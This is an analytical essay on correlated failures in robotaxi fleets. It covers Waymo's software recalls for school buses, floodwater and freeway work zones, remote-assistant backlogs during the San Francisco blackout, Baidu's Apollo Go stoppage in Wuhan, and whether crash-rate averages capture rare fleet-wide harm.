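Rollback works only if an earlier version lacks the defect. For five of the six Waymo recalls up to June 2026, the period covered by the recall starts on 17 March 2022. The filings list no earlier driverless release without the flaw, so Waymo had nothing to go back to. Only the school bus defect came with a particular update, and Waymo fixed it by writing new software instead of returning to the release before 20 August. Waymo did not explain why, but the older version would also have lacked the newer one's improvements, some of which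 may have concerned safety. The repair was completed eight weeks after the first known case.

A faster option is to change where and when the cars drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and went in anyway. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company restricted all 3,791 cars that day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding. An operator can change a whole fleet's behavior within hours when it only has to restrict where the cars drive, but a mistaken or malicious instruction could reach every car just as quickly.

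### Repairs that did not hold

Updates also let a company repair every car, which is the best argument against treating shared software mainly as a danger. In an ordinary recall, some owners never bring their cars in, so those cars keep the defect for years. After the school bus failures, Waymo updated all 3,067 cars within two weeks. It also sent its fleet new software after the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. When a human driver hits a badly towed pickup, by contrast, other drivers do not learn from it.

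Several of Waymo's repairs seem to have worked, since none of its later recalls in the table concerns a towed vehicle, a utility pole or a gate. This is not proof, because a few collisions might not lead to a new recall, and Waymo wrote only that its update had "significantly reduced" the likelihood of hitting barriers. Still, a fleet that stops making a mistake after the second time has an advantage over a million drivers who each have to learn separately.

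The argument depends on the update removing the defect. In at least one other case, the update did not fix the problem. Federal investigators suspect the same of an update in another case, and in a third, Waymo had no repair to send.

#### School buses

When Waymo announced the school bus recall in December 2025, it said it believed its updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering nearly 3,000 of Waymo's cars. Claims Journal reported that most of the violations that concerned the agency had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

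That fact alone does not show whether the repair failed. The defective release was in broad use for about two months, while the new inquiry came a year after the repair was completed. The fleet also grew by almost half over that year, so its cars encountered more school buses. Even if the repair prevented most violations, more could have occurred after it than before. The fair comparison is the number of violations per school bus encountered before and after the repair.

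The early figures suggest that the August release was not the only cause. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) cites Texas officials who counted at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year. Waymo attributed only 12 citations, across all its cities, to the defect in its recall. The two totals are not strictly comparable, because not every passing leads to a citation. But if some cars passed school buses for other reasons, they could continue to do so even after a repair completely removed the defect Waymo described.

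#### Floodwater

Waymo had no software repair when it filed the flood recall. NHTSA described the defect more bluntly than Waymo did, writing that a car may slow down and then drive into standing water. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep cars away from places where they might encounter such water while it developed a final one.

The restrictions protect people only where Waymo can predict that a road will flood. A blocked drain or a burst pipe can flood a street without any warning in the weather forecast, and a car that got there would still tend to slow down and continue. A flood can also cover many streets at once, so any gap in the restrictions could affect several cars together.

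#### Freeway work zones

Waymo tried to solve the work zone problem twice before November 2026. After its cars entered work zones in Phoenix in April, it limited freeway driving until it had introduced ways for the cars to learn of closures and respond to them better. Those cars had driven past ramp closure signs and into work that the road authorities had planned, so better information about closures was a sensible remedy. But on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones. Waymo attributed this to software that failed to recognise the work zone, or gave more weight to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway.

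Waymo halted freeway driving again and decided on a recall on 8 June. It told ABC7 Los Angeles that it had identified "an area of improvement" (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* called driving on closed freeways or in construction lanes both illegal and highly dangerous.

In an amended filing of 2 July, Waymo said its new software recognised work zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. The software also responded better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a work zone, and improved how it identified planned roadworks. It started the update on 16 June, began to return to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

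The next incidents Waymo reported began on 1 October, more than three months after its return to freeways. There were eight by 6 November, according to Rivers, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, as Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported. The next day, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

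On 11 November the California DMV added a freeway ban to Waymo's permit. The DMV told Paoletto (2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) that Waymo's cars had kept entering work zones despite corrective actions and earlier restrictions. Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too. It had now halted freeway rides in California over safety twice in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

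Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November. It described the cause as "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and continue, and treated this as a separate defect from the one in June. That may be correct in engineering terms, since the October and November cars may have failed at a different step in the software, but it makes little difference to road workers in the closed lane. California judged the cars by their behavior, and by that standard neither the April measures nor the June update had been enough.

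The apparent gap over the summer also shows why it is hard to judge a repair by a quiet period. The update may have worked, or the cars may not have met the kind of closure they still could not handle during those three months. Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash had a similar weakness, since it showed only that the new software could handle one known event. Engineers can test most versions of a fairly narrow problem, such as a towed pickup at an odd angle, but lane closures are harder to test because they vary with the contractor, the road, the light and the number of knocked-over cones.

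Waymo responds to such criticism by saying that its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers would on comparable roads. Rivers cites the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes. Even if the 95% figure is right, it is an average over all driving, nearly all of which takes place far from any road crew. A fleet could be much safer than human drivers overall and still be unusually dangerous to people who work on freeways. Eleven entries into closed lanes without an injury are also too few to show that entering them is safe.

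Keeping the cars away from the hazard was the strongest protection in these cases. Waymo could do this within a day for floods, and across all its markets for freeways, because it controls the whole fleet. At the end of November 2026, it was still working on a remedy for closed lanes, and its cars were staying off freeways.

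## Shared remote staff and cloud services: San Francisco and Wuhan

The defects behind Waymo's recalls were in software installed on every car. Robotaxis also depend on remote staff and cloud services. If the staff are too busy to answer, or the cars lose contact with the cloud services, many cars can stop within the same hour. Large groups of robotaxis stopped in traffic in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026. The two events probably had different causes.

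### What remote assistants do

When a robotaxi sends a request for help, a remote assistant looks at the scene through the car's sensors and replies with information or a suggestion. Early in 2026, seven American companies described this work in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) likens the assistants at Aurora, a driverless-truck company, to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo's letter rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Waymo's assistants answer one request, usually within seconds, and then return to a general pool to wait for the next, without watching any particular car.

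Remote assistants' tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle. They almost never steer. Tesla allows remote steering as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

All seven companies say that the car checks each suggestion and can refuse it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives reason to doubt this by citing an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from an assistant. A wrong answer misleads one car, but a shortage of assistants affects every car that needs an answer, so what the cars do while they wait matters more for a whole fleet.

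Companies plan differently for remote assistants being unavailable or overloaded. If nobody answers an Aurora truck for any reason, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and can reduce the number of robotaxis available when they are overloaded. Waymo's cars should find a place to pull over if they lose their connection. But Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that a car that has asked for confirmation at a dark traffic signal waits until an assistant responds, which suggests that it had no fallback for a long queue.

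### How many cars one assistant covers

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide on 17 February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. This ratio is only a guide, because some cars are always parked or charging, and some of the 70 assistants deal with collisions and the police. Waymo treated the exact ratio as a trade secret in the letter to Markey.

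If Waymo still had 70 assistants on duty in November 2026, when its fleet reached 4,488 cars, each would have covered 64. To keep the February ratio with 20,000 cars, it would need about 470 assistants on duty. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress, a website on social and economic trends, though they have since loosened the rule.

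Human Progress takes Waymo's ratio as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without help. That is a fair inference, since 70 people could not guide 3,000 cars minute by minute. But the same ratio leaves few people to spare when many cars need help at once. Waymo told Markey that its cars were making fewer requests per mile and that staffing would change accordingly. If so, improvements in ordinary driving let the company employ fewer assistants per car, which worsens the shortage on days when the cars cannot drive normally.

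All seven companies declined to tell Markey's office how often their cars request help, so nobody outside the companies can work out how much spare capacity they have.

Waymo's remote assistants work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. If one centre fails, the others take over its work, which protects the fleet against losing staff but not against a surge in requests. Sharing assistants between cities lets them help wherever demand is highest, but unless Waymo reserves some for each city, a blackout in San Francisco could make a car in Phoenix wait longer for help.

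### The San Francisco blackout

Fortune reported that a substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers there. Many traffic signals went dark. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's cars can do this too, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go.

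Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked well in smaller outages. This time, the cars sent so many requests that the assistants fell behind.

The city's transit agency gave its own account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which it also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency management departments. The table combines that account with Waymo's.

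| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo's cars detect the first dark signals |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| 3:00 to 8:00 pm | Emergency dispatchers call Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests to remote assistants rise far above their usual level |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the parking and recall of its cars |
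| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped robotaxis |

Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. But city records show that firefighters who arrived at the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo car out of the way, and that dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 pm. Both accounts can be right if a few cars got stuck during the afternoon and the backlog formed only around 5 pm.

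Callers to the hotline also had to wait. The 31 calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. San Francisco had already had trouble with the hotline during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times without an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### Crossings and stoppages

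Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo withheld the number of stalled cars at a regulatory hearing on 9 January 2026. Waymo released the figures three weeks later. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, somebody had to retrieve the car by hand in at least 63 cases. SFCTA also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that appears to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

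Waymo emphasizes that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. There was about one stop for every four or five crossings. The true rate at dark signals must be lower, because Waymo's count of stops includes some caused by other drivers, congestion or ordinary road conditions. Most crossings evidently went well, so the cars could handle a dark signal.

Neither figure shows how long the cars blocked the road. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, so the stops total at least 53 hours. The actual total could be far higher, and Waymo declined at a city hearing to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The 7,000 crossings are also a total for the whole day, so the cars could have done much worse in some hours than the daily average suggests.

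The city counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warned that its staff had been too busy to record many others, and that it could not cleanly separate the effect of the robotaxis from that of the outage. Human drivers were also stuck, and the city's trains were running a reduced service.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that outside experts at first suspected the outage had knocked out mobile phone networks, cutting the cars off from the remote centres. Waymo's later account makes this unlikely as the main cause, because a surge of requests reached the assistants, so many cars must have had a working connection. Some may still have lost theirs.

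### How a backlog grows

A simple example shows how a queue can grow from nothing to a crisis in half an hour. The numbers are invented, because Waymo has not published its own. Suppose that 40 assistants are on duty and each answers one request a minute. As long as fewer than 40 requests arrive each minute, cars rarely wait long. Now suppose a blackout raises the number to 60. The assistants fall behind by 20 a minute:

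requests waiting after t minutes = (60 − 40) × t

After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting. The assistants clear 40 a minute, so a car that joins the queue then waits 15 minutes. If requests then fall to 30 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only ten a minute, so delays continue for an hour after the surge ends.

A real fleet could not keep sending requests at that rate, because a waiting car doesn't reach any more junctions. If 800 cars each need a confirmation after every ten minutes of driving, they send 80 requests a minute when all of them are moving, twice as many as 40 assistants can answer. Cars pile up at junctions until only 400 are moving and requests fall to 40 a minute. From then on, about half the fleet is stationary at any time and each stop lasts ten minutes, though every car gets an answer and drives on.

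With 60 assistants, the number of stationary cars would fall to about 200. If the cars requested help only once every half hour, the original 40 assistants could keep up. Less frequent requests can therefore reduce the number of stationary cars more than hiring 50% more assistants.

These calculations leave out the cars' effect on one another. Bryant Walker Smith, a scholar of automated driving law, noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests freeing particular cars before others, which is hard for an operator that treats each car as independent. If assistants answer requests in order of arrival, for example, they may tell a car to proceed while the robotaxi in front of it is still 300th in the queue. Smith also suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the shortage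 of staff alone. He was speculating before Waymo had explained what happened, but Waymo later told the city that it was creating a way to prioritise operational problems.

The blackout therefore involved several of the ways cars can fail together. The dark signals were a common cause, since they led cars all over the area to send the same request to remote staff. The worst delays came from competition for a limited service, as each request lengthened the wait for the others. There was also a cascade, as stopped robotaxis trapped the cars behind them. Finally, Waymo suspended the whole robotaxi service with one command.

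In Perrow's terms, the fleet became more tightly coupled during the afternoon. At one o'clock, a car could wait a few seconds for an answer without affecting any other car. By half past five, there was no spare capacity, and one more request from one side of the city delayed cars on the other.

### A failure of management or of software

In Fortune, Koopman called the stoppage an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. Waymo lacked the capacity to help so many robotaxis at once, and Koopman thought it should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble.

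At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's managers gave two reasons for the delay: PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic, and Waymo's protocol was to let passengers finish their trips. Both reasons are understandable, since leaving passengers on a dark street is also risky. But when a queue grows by 20 requests a minute, every minute of delay does harm.

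The trouble also continued after the operator suspended rides. The city received most of its reports after 5:55 pm. Some may have been late reports of earlier problems, but the cars still had to return to a depot or find parking, and each dark traffic signal on the way could prompt another request for remote assistance. If an operator waits to suspend rides until its remote assistants are overloaded, it may still need them to get its cars off the road.

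Koopman's description is right about the decisions that evening, but it understates the software's role. The cars could usually cross a dark signal, yet the software still made some of them send a request to remote staff first and then wait indefinitely. Waymo has since changed both the management and the software. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise, and Waymo can mark an area as blacked out so that its cars there send fewer requests.

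The blackout resembles one of Perrow's system accidents, because no part of the fleet had broken down. Each car followed a cautious rule and the assistants did their work, but together they produced a traffic jam. The comparison fits less well in that Waymo could have foreseen the interaction. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that the problem should have been obvious, since "California loses power all the time". Smith also points out that in late 2024 a federal advisory committee recommended planning for such emergencies. Waymo knew about blackouts and its own confirmation rule, but had not adjusted the rule as the fleet grew.

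### The stranded cars of 4 July 2026

Waymo's changes after the blackout dealt mainly with dark traffic signals. Half a year later, after the Independence Day fireworks, dozens of its cars got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a large San Francisco park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power, and tow trucks had to remove them, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

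A robotaxi's computers and sensors draw power even when the car is stationary. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes cars that apparently used up their batteries in a traffic jam and then blocked traffic. Waymo's employees and the fire department needed several hours to reach the cars and clear them. Waymo blamed congestion for disrupting its normal operations, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*.

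The congestion was a common cause of the failures, and the dead cars then started a cascade by lengthening the jam for the cars behind them. The stranded cars also had to share a limited number of tow crews. No published account mentions a shortage of remote assistants, and an assistant could have done little for a car with an empty battery.

Waymo did not create the traffic. Human drivers can also run out of fuel in a jam, but a driver who sees the gauge falling can turn off the engine, leave early or push the car to the side. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, took the matter up with the state. The city cannot regulate robotaxis itself.

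### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began to receive reports that robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The first cars may have stopped somewhat earlier. Traffic officials and Apollo Go staff went out to deal with the stopped cars.

In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) describes the experience of one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated stretch of Wuhan's Third Ring Road. The app still showed the trip as under way, and customer service did not pick up. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy passing traffic. The 20-minute journey took nearly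 two hours.

One passenger pressed the emergency button several times and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) relays the account of another passenger, who got through on the emergency button in about a dozen seconds, was told there was a network fault, and got out. The emergency line evidently worked for some cars and failed for others, perhaps because too many people were calling.

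Police said that nobody was injured, although videos online showed other vehicles running into the back of some stopped cars.

### What is known about the cause

The police attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure" and said that they were still investigating. This could mean almost anything from a software defect to a broken server. More specific explanations come from weaker sources:

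| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| At least 100 cars stopped | A traffic officer in a video that the news outlet The Paper published |
| A network fault stopped the cars | An automated message in one car and a customer service worker |
| The cars lost contact with Baidu's central computers | Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, as the likelier explanation |
| An unexpected event triggered the cars' safety self-check | An unnamed person in the industry |
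| A cloud system failed | Chinese news reports, without a named official source |

The figure of 100 deserves some confidence because Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) attributes it to a traffic police officer, but it is a minimum. The explanations in the table are compatible, since a cloud service failure could have cut the cars' connection to the service, and each car could then have stopped as a precaution. Nobody has published evidence that this happened.

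The passengers' accounts offer some evidence of a fault on Baidu's side. Passengers could use their phones, and at least one car's emergency line worked, so the city's mobile networks were not completely down. That would fit an overloaded or broken central service better than a general loss of signal. A faulty software update is also possible.

If the cloud explanation is right, the Wuhan stoppage was a common-cause failure, because every car depended on the same remote service. The cars would also have been tightly coupled to that service, in Perrow's sense, since they apparently couldn't continue for long without it. Trouble built up over an afternoon in San Francisco, whereas the Wuhan cars seem to have stopped almost together, though this is also uncertain because no log of when each car stopped is public.

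Lost connections and map faults had disrupted robotaxi services well before 2026. Cruise cars blocked traffic in 2022 after losing their connection, and San Francisco officials reported dozens of robotaxi standstills before California approved wider commercial service in August 2023. FintecDaily reports that several Apollo Go cars stopped in the street in Wuhan and held up traffic in July 2024, and that a map fault interrupted the service the following month.

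### Why the whole fleet did not stop

The Wuhan failure seems to have stopped only part of Apollo Go's fleet in the city, although the failure of a service shared by every car might be expected to stop them all. According to an AI-generated summary on Caixin Global's page, the fleet had over 1,000 cars in late 2024. If that figure is roughly right and close to 100 cars stopped, about a tenth of the fleet was affected. The true share could be larger or smaller, since more than 100 cars may have stopped and the fleet may have had well over 1,000.

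Several things could explain why the police did not count every Baidu car as stranded. Baidu may divide its cars among several servers, and perhaps only one failed. The cars may have been running different software releases. Some were probably parked or charging, and a car waiting at the kerb for a passenger would not have blocked anything. Others may have lost the same service but managed to pull over, so the police never counted them.

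If one server out of ten failed, Baidu had already contained most of the damage by dividing the fleet among servers, and dividing it further would help. If every car lost its connection but only some were in a traffic lane, the same fault at rush hour could be far worse. A list of each car's software release, server, location and stopping time would probably show which happened. Baidu has this data, but no public source explains why some cars stopped and others did not.

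The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause stops every car, so it would overestimate how many cars stop in this kind of event. A city that prepared only for a complete stop might be surprised by a partial one, in which hundreds of working robotaxis keep driving into streets blocked by the stopped ones.

### The permit freeze and the return to Wuhan

Apollo Go suspended its service across Wuhan the next day. Later in April, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles. Reuters, which could not immediately verify the report, said the freeze prevented companies from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting new trials or expanding into more cities. Pony.ai and WeRide, two other large Chinese operators, said their existing services were running normally.

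A failure in one company's cars slowed the growth of rivals that may have shared none of its software or servers, because the government had authority over all their permits. The freeze was looser than the order that stopped Cruise in California, since cars already on the road could keep driving. It gave officials time to inspect other fleets for the same weakness, but it also delayed companies that may not have had it.

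China later resumed issuing permits in some cities, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*, which cited The Straits Times. Momenta, another developer, received one of the first new permits, for trials in Shenzhen.

Apollo Go returned to Wuhan at the start of August, about four months after the stoppage. Passengers could call cars in the Wuhan Economic and Technological Development Zone, Caidian and Hanyang. According to FintecDaily, the reopened areas did not include the busiest parts of the city. Rides were easy to get in the development zone, but some people in Caidian waited a long time without finding a car.

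On 2 April, a city transport official promised that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation and the company's corrections. By 5 September, Baidu had still not disclosed what caused the failure or how it had fixed it, so other operators could not check their own systems for the same fault, and passengers could not judge whether the cars that came back were less likely to stop. On 18 August, Apollo Go updated its terms of service to list network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures among the known risks that passengers accept when they order a ride.

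### Whether a stop in the road is a safe stop

People in the field disagree about whether standing still in a traffic lane counts as a minimal risk condition, the safe stop that a driverless car should reach when it can't continue. The unnamed industry source in FintecDaily's report described the Wuhan stops as a deliberate safety strategy and compared them with Waymo's in San Francisco. On this view, a car that can't determine how to proceed avoids the worst outcome by staying still.

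Smith disagrees, and has argued for four years that SAE J3016, the engineering standard that sorts automated driving into levels, should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. A level 4 system has to reach such a condition without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith says a car arguably belongs in level 3 if it pauses in live traffic where a human driver would not, while it waits for remote assistance. The distinction matters because companies promote their robotaxis as fully autonomous.

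Waymo could reply that its cars remained in control throughout and that waiting is better than entering a junction at the wrong moment. This is convincing for a pause of a few seconds, since a careful human driver may also hesitate at a dark signal. It is much less so for ten minutes, because a human driver would eventually edge across, turn off or pull over. Smith's comparison with human behaviour is therefore most useful for limiting how long a car may wait, though nobody has agreed what the limit should be.

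Zhu, the professor at Tongji University, thinks the cars in Wuhan should ideally have been able to pull over to the roadside. Lu's car left the main carriageway once the emergency system responded, so at least that car could still drive and had somewhere to go.

Pulling over can also be dangerous. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 did so while pulling over to clear the traffic lane. A car that has just lost its connection may also lack the latest information about closed roads, and an elevated road without a shoulder may have nowhere to pull over. A rule that always favours pulling over, or always favours stopping in the lane, will be wrong in some places.

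The usual definition also applies to one car at a time. Stopping may well be the least risky choice for a single robotaxi, but when a hundred do it on the same evening, some will stop beside or behind others and block the road completely.

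## How much harm could a fleet failure do?

When robotaxis block a road together, they usually cause a traffic jam, which seldom kills anyone. This supports a revised version of the claim that driverless cars have little catastrophic potential. In this version, even if a shared fault disables a whole fleet, the total harm stays small because each car can hurt only the few people near it. The revised claim would be wrong if stopped cars seriously harmed people far away, or if a shared fault made many cars drive dangerously at once.

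### The average

On an ordinary day, robotaxis seem to hurt far fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo publishes a running comparison with human drivers, which now covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research organisation, made a separate comparison. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covers about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The table gives the number of vehicles in crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault.

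| Source | Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| IIHS | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| IIHS | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that operators must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records and traffic volumes from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward because people don't report roughly 32% of injury crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues instead read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would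 have reported each one. They kept 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on which human drivers it is compared with. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. IIHS, which used the wider urban area and did not correct for unreported crashes, got 1.27. Waymo's cars had a lower rate than either benchmark, so it is fairly certain that they have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

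Both benchmarks also include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than these drivers have does not by itself make a fleet safe. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbag figures, which fell by as much as its injury figures, do not depend on whether anybody is in the car.

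By the IIHS figures, human drivers would be in only about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles on similar roads. Waymo accepts that it has driven too little for a statistical comparison of deaths. Koopman made the same point in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, when Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week. Koopman estimated that, at that rate, the company might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average American driver. Waymo now drives much more, so it would need less time.

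A report by Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars have a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than New York's existing for-hire fleet. Miller (2026) rejects this claim, and it is hard to reconcile with Waymo's figures, which imply three such crashes where the benchmark predicts about 58. But Waymo compiled those figures itself. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends them but quotes an expert who concedes that outside evaluators would be more credible. Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for most other operators, because those companies publish few or no mileage figures. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reported that IIHS considers current data collection inadequate for monitoring safety continuously.

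### What a good average leaves out

Even an accurate average would reveal little about rare failures that affect many cars at once. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo had driven just over 220 million miles through March 2026, so almost a fifth of its 271 million miles came in the following three months. At that pace, the whole record amounts to about sixteen months of driving. The chance of seeing no deadly fleet failure in sixteen months would be about 26% if such failures happened once a year on average, and about 88% if they happened once in ten years.

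Such a failure could still outweigh years of safer driving. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo covers about 205 million miles a year. Human drivers would have about 4.5 fatal crashes over that distance, based on the IIHS rate. Even if Waymo prevented all of them, a single failure that killed 200 people would cancel more than forty years of that benefit. A larger fleet would save more lives each year, but the same failure might also kill more people.

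Waymo's confidence intervals treat crashes as independent random events, so they don't account for correlated failures. The comparison also counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. If a stopped Waymo car delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death isn't counted.

### Stop failures and motion failures

In a stop failure, cars stand still where they obstruct or endanger others. In a motion failure, they keep driving but do something dangerous, such as entering a closed lane. One car can do both, as the Cruise car did when it dragged a pedestrian and then stopped on her legs.

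So far, only stop failures have affected many cars at once. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during the San Francisco blackout, and at least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in Wuhan. Motion failures have involved far fewer cars, such as the seven Waymo cars that entered Bay Area freeway work zones on one day. No published account describes dozens of robotaxis driving dangerously in the same hour.

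This difference is partly by design. Engineers make stopping the usual response to a lost connection, an unclear scene or a fault in the car, so many different problems end in a stop. A motion failure occurs only if the software chooses a dangerous path without detecting a problem, which usually takes a particular trigger on the road.

### What stopped cars have done

A stopped car can injure people when another vehicle hits it. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. Front-to-rear crashes make up 88 of its roughly 183 injury crashes. IIHS found that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but with only 13 such crashes, the result is consistent with no difference. These averages include cars that stopped unexpectedly, but they come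 from surface streets. When a car stops on a freeway, drivers behind it have less time to react and the impact is more violent.

A stopped driverless car can also harm someone several streets away by blocking an emergency vehicle. At 1:58 am on 1 March 2026, the first call came in about a shooting in Austin that killed four people, including the gunman, and wounded 15 others. About eight minutes later, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance, an emergency medical commander told city officials, according to the Austin Chronicle. The ambulance took another route.

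Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) quoted a spokesperson for the same service, who said that a police officer had moved the car quickly and that the delay had no significant effect on patients. Officials later said as many as five Waymo cars had blocked responders during the incident, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The larger count matters because if one car stops among the police cars, closures and people on foot around a shooting, others running the same software may well stop nearby.

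After a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, an empty Waymo car blocked emergency crews until a deputy constable got in and drove it away (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (OECD, 2026) gives the delay as more than three minutes and adds that a remote worker asked for the officer's identification before helping. That summary is AI-generated, so these details are less certain than the blockage, which the officer's body camera recorded. Neither source attributes a death to the delay.

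San Francisco had similar trouble during its blackout. Axios reported that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had heard Waymo's cars were blocking some emergency vehicles and had called the company's chief executive to get the cars off the road. By July 2026, a city supervisor was proposing fines for companies whose cars impede emergency response, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026).

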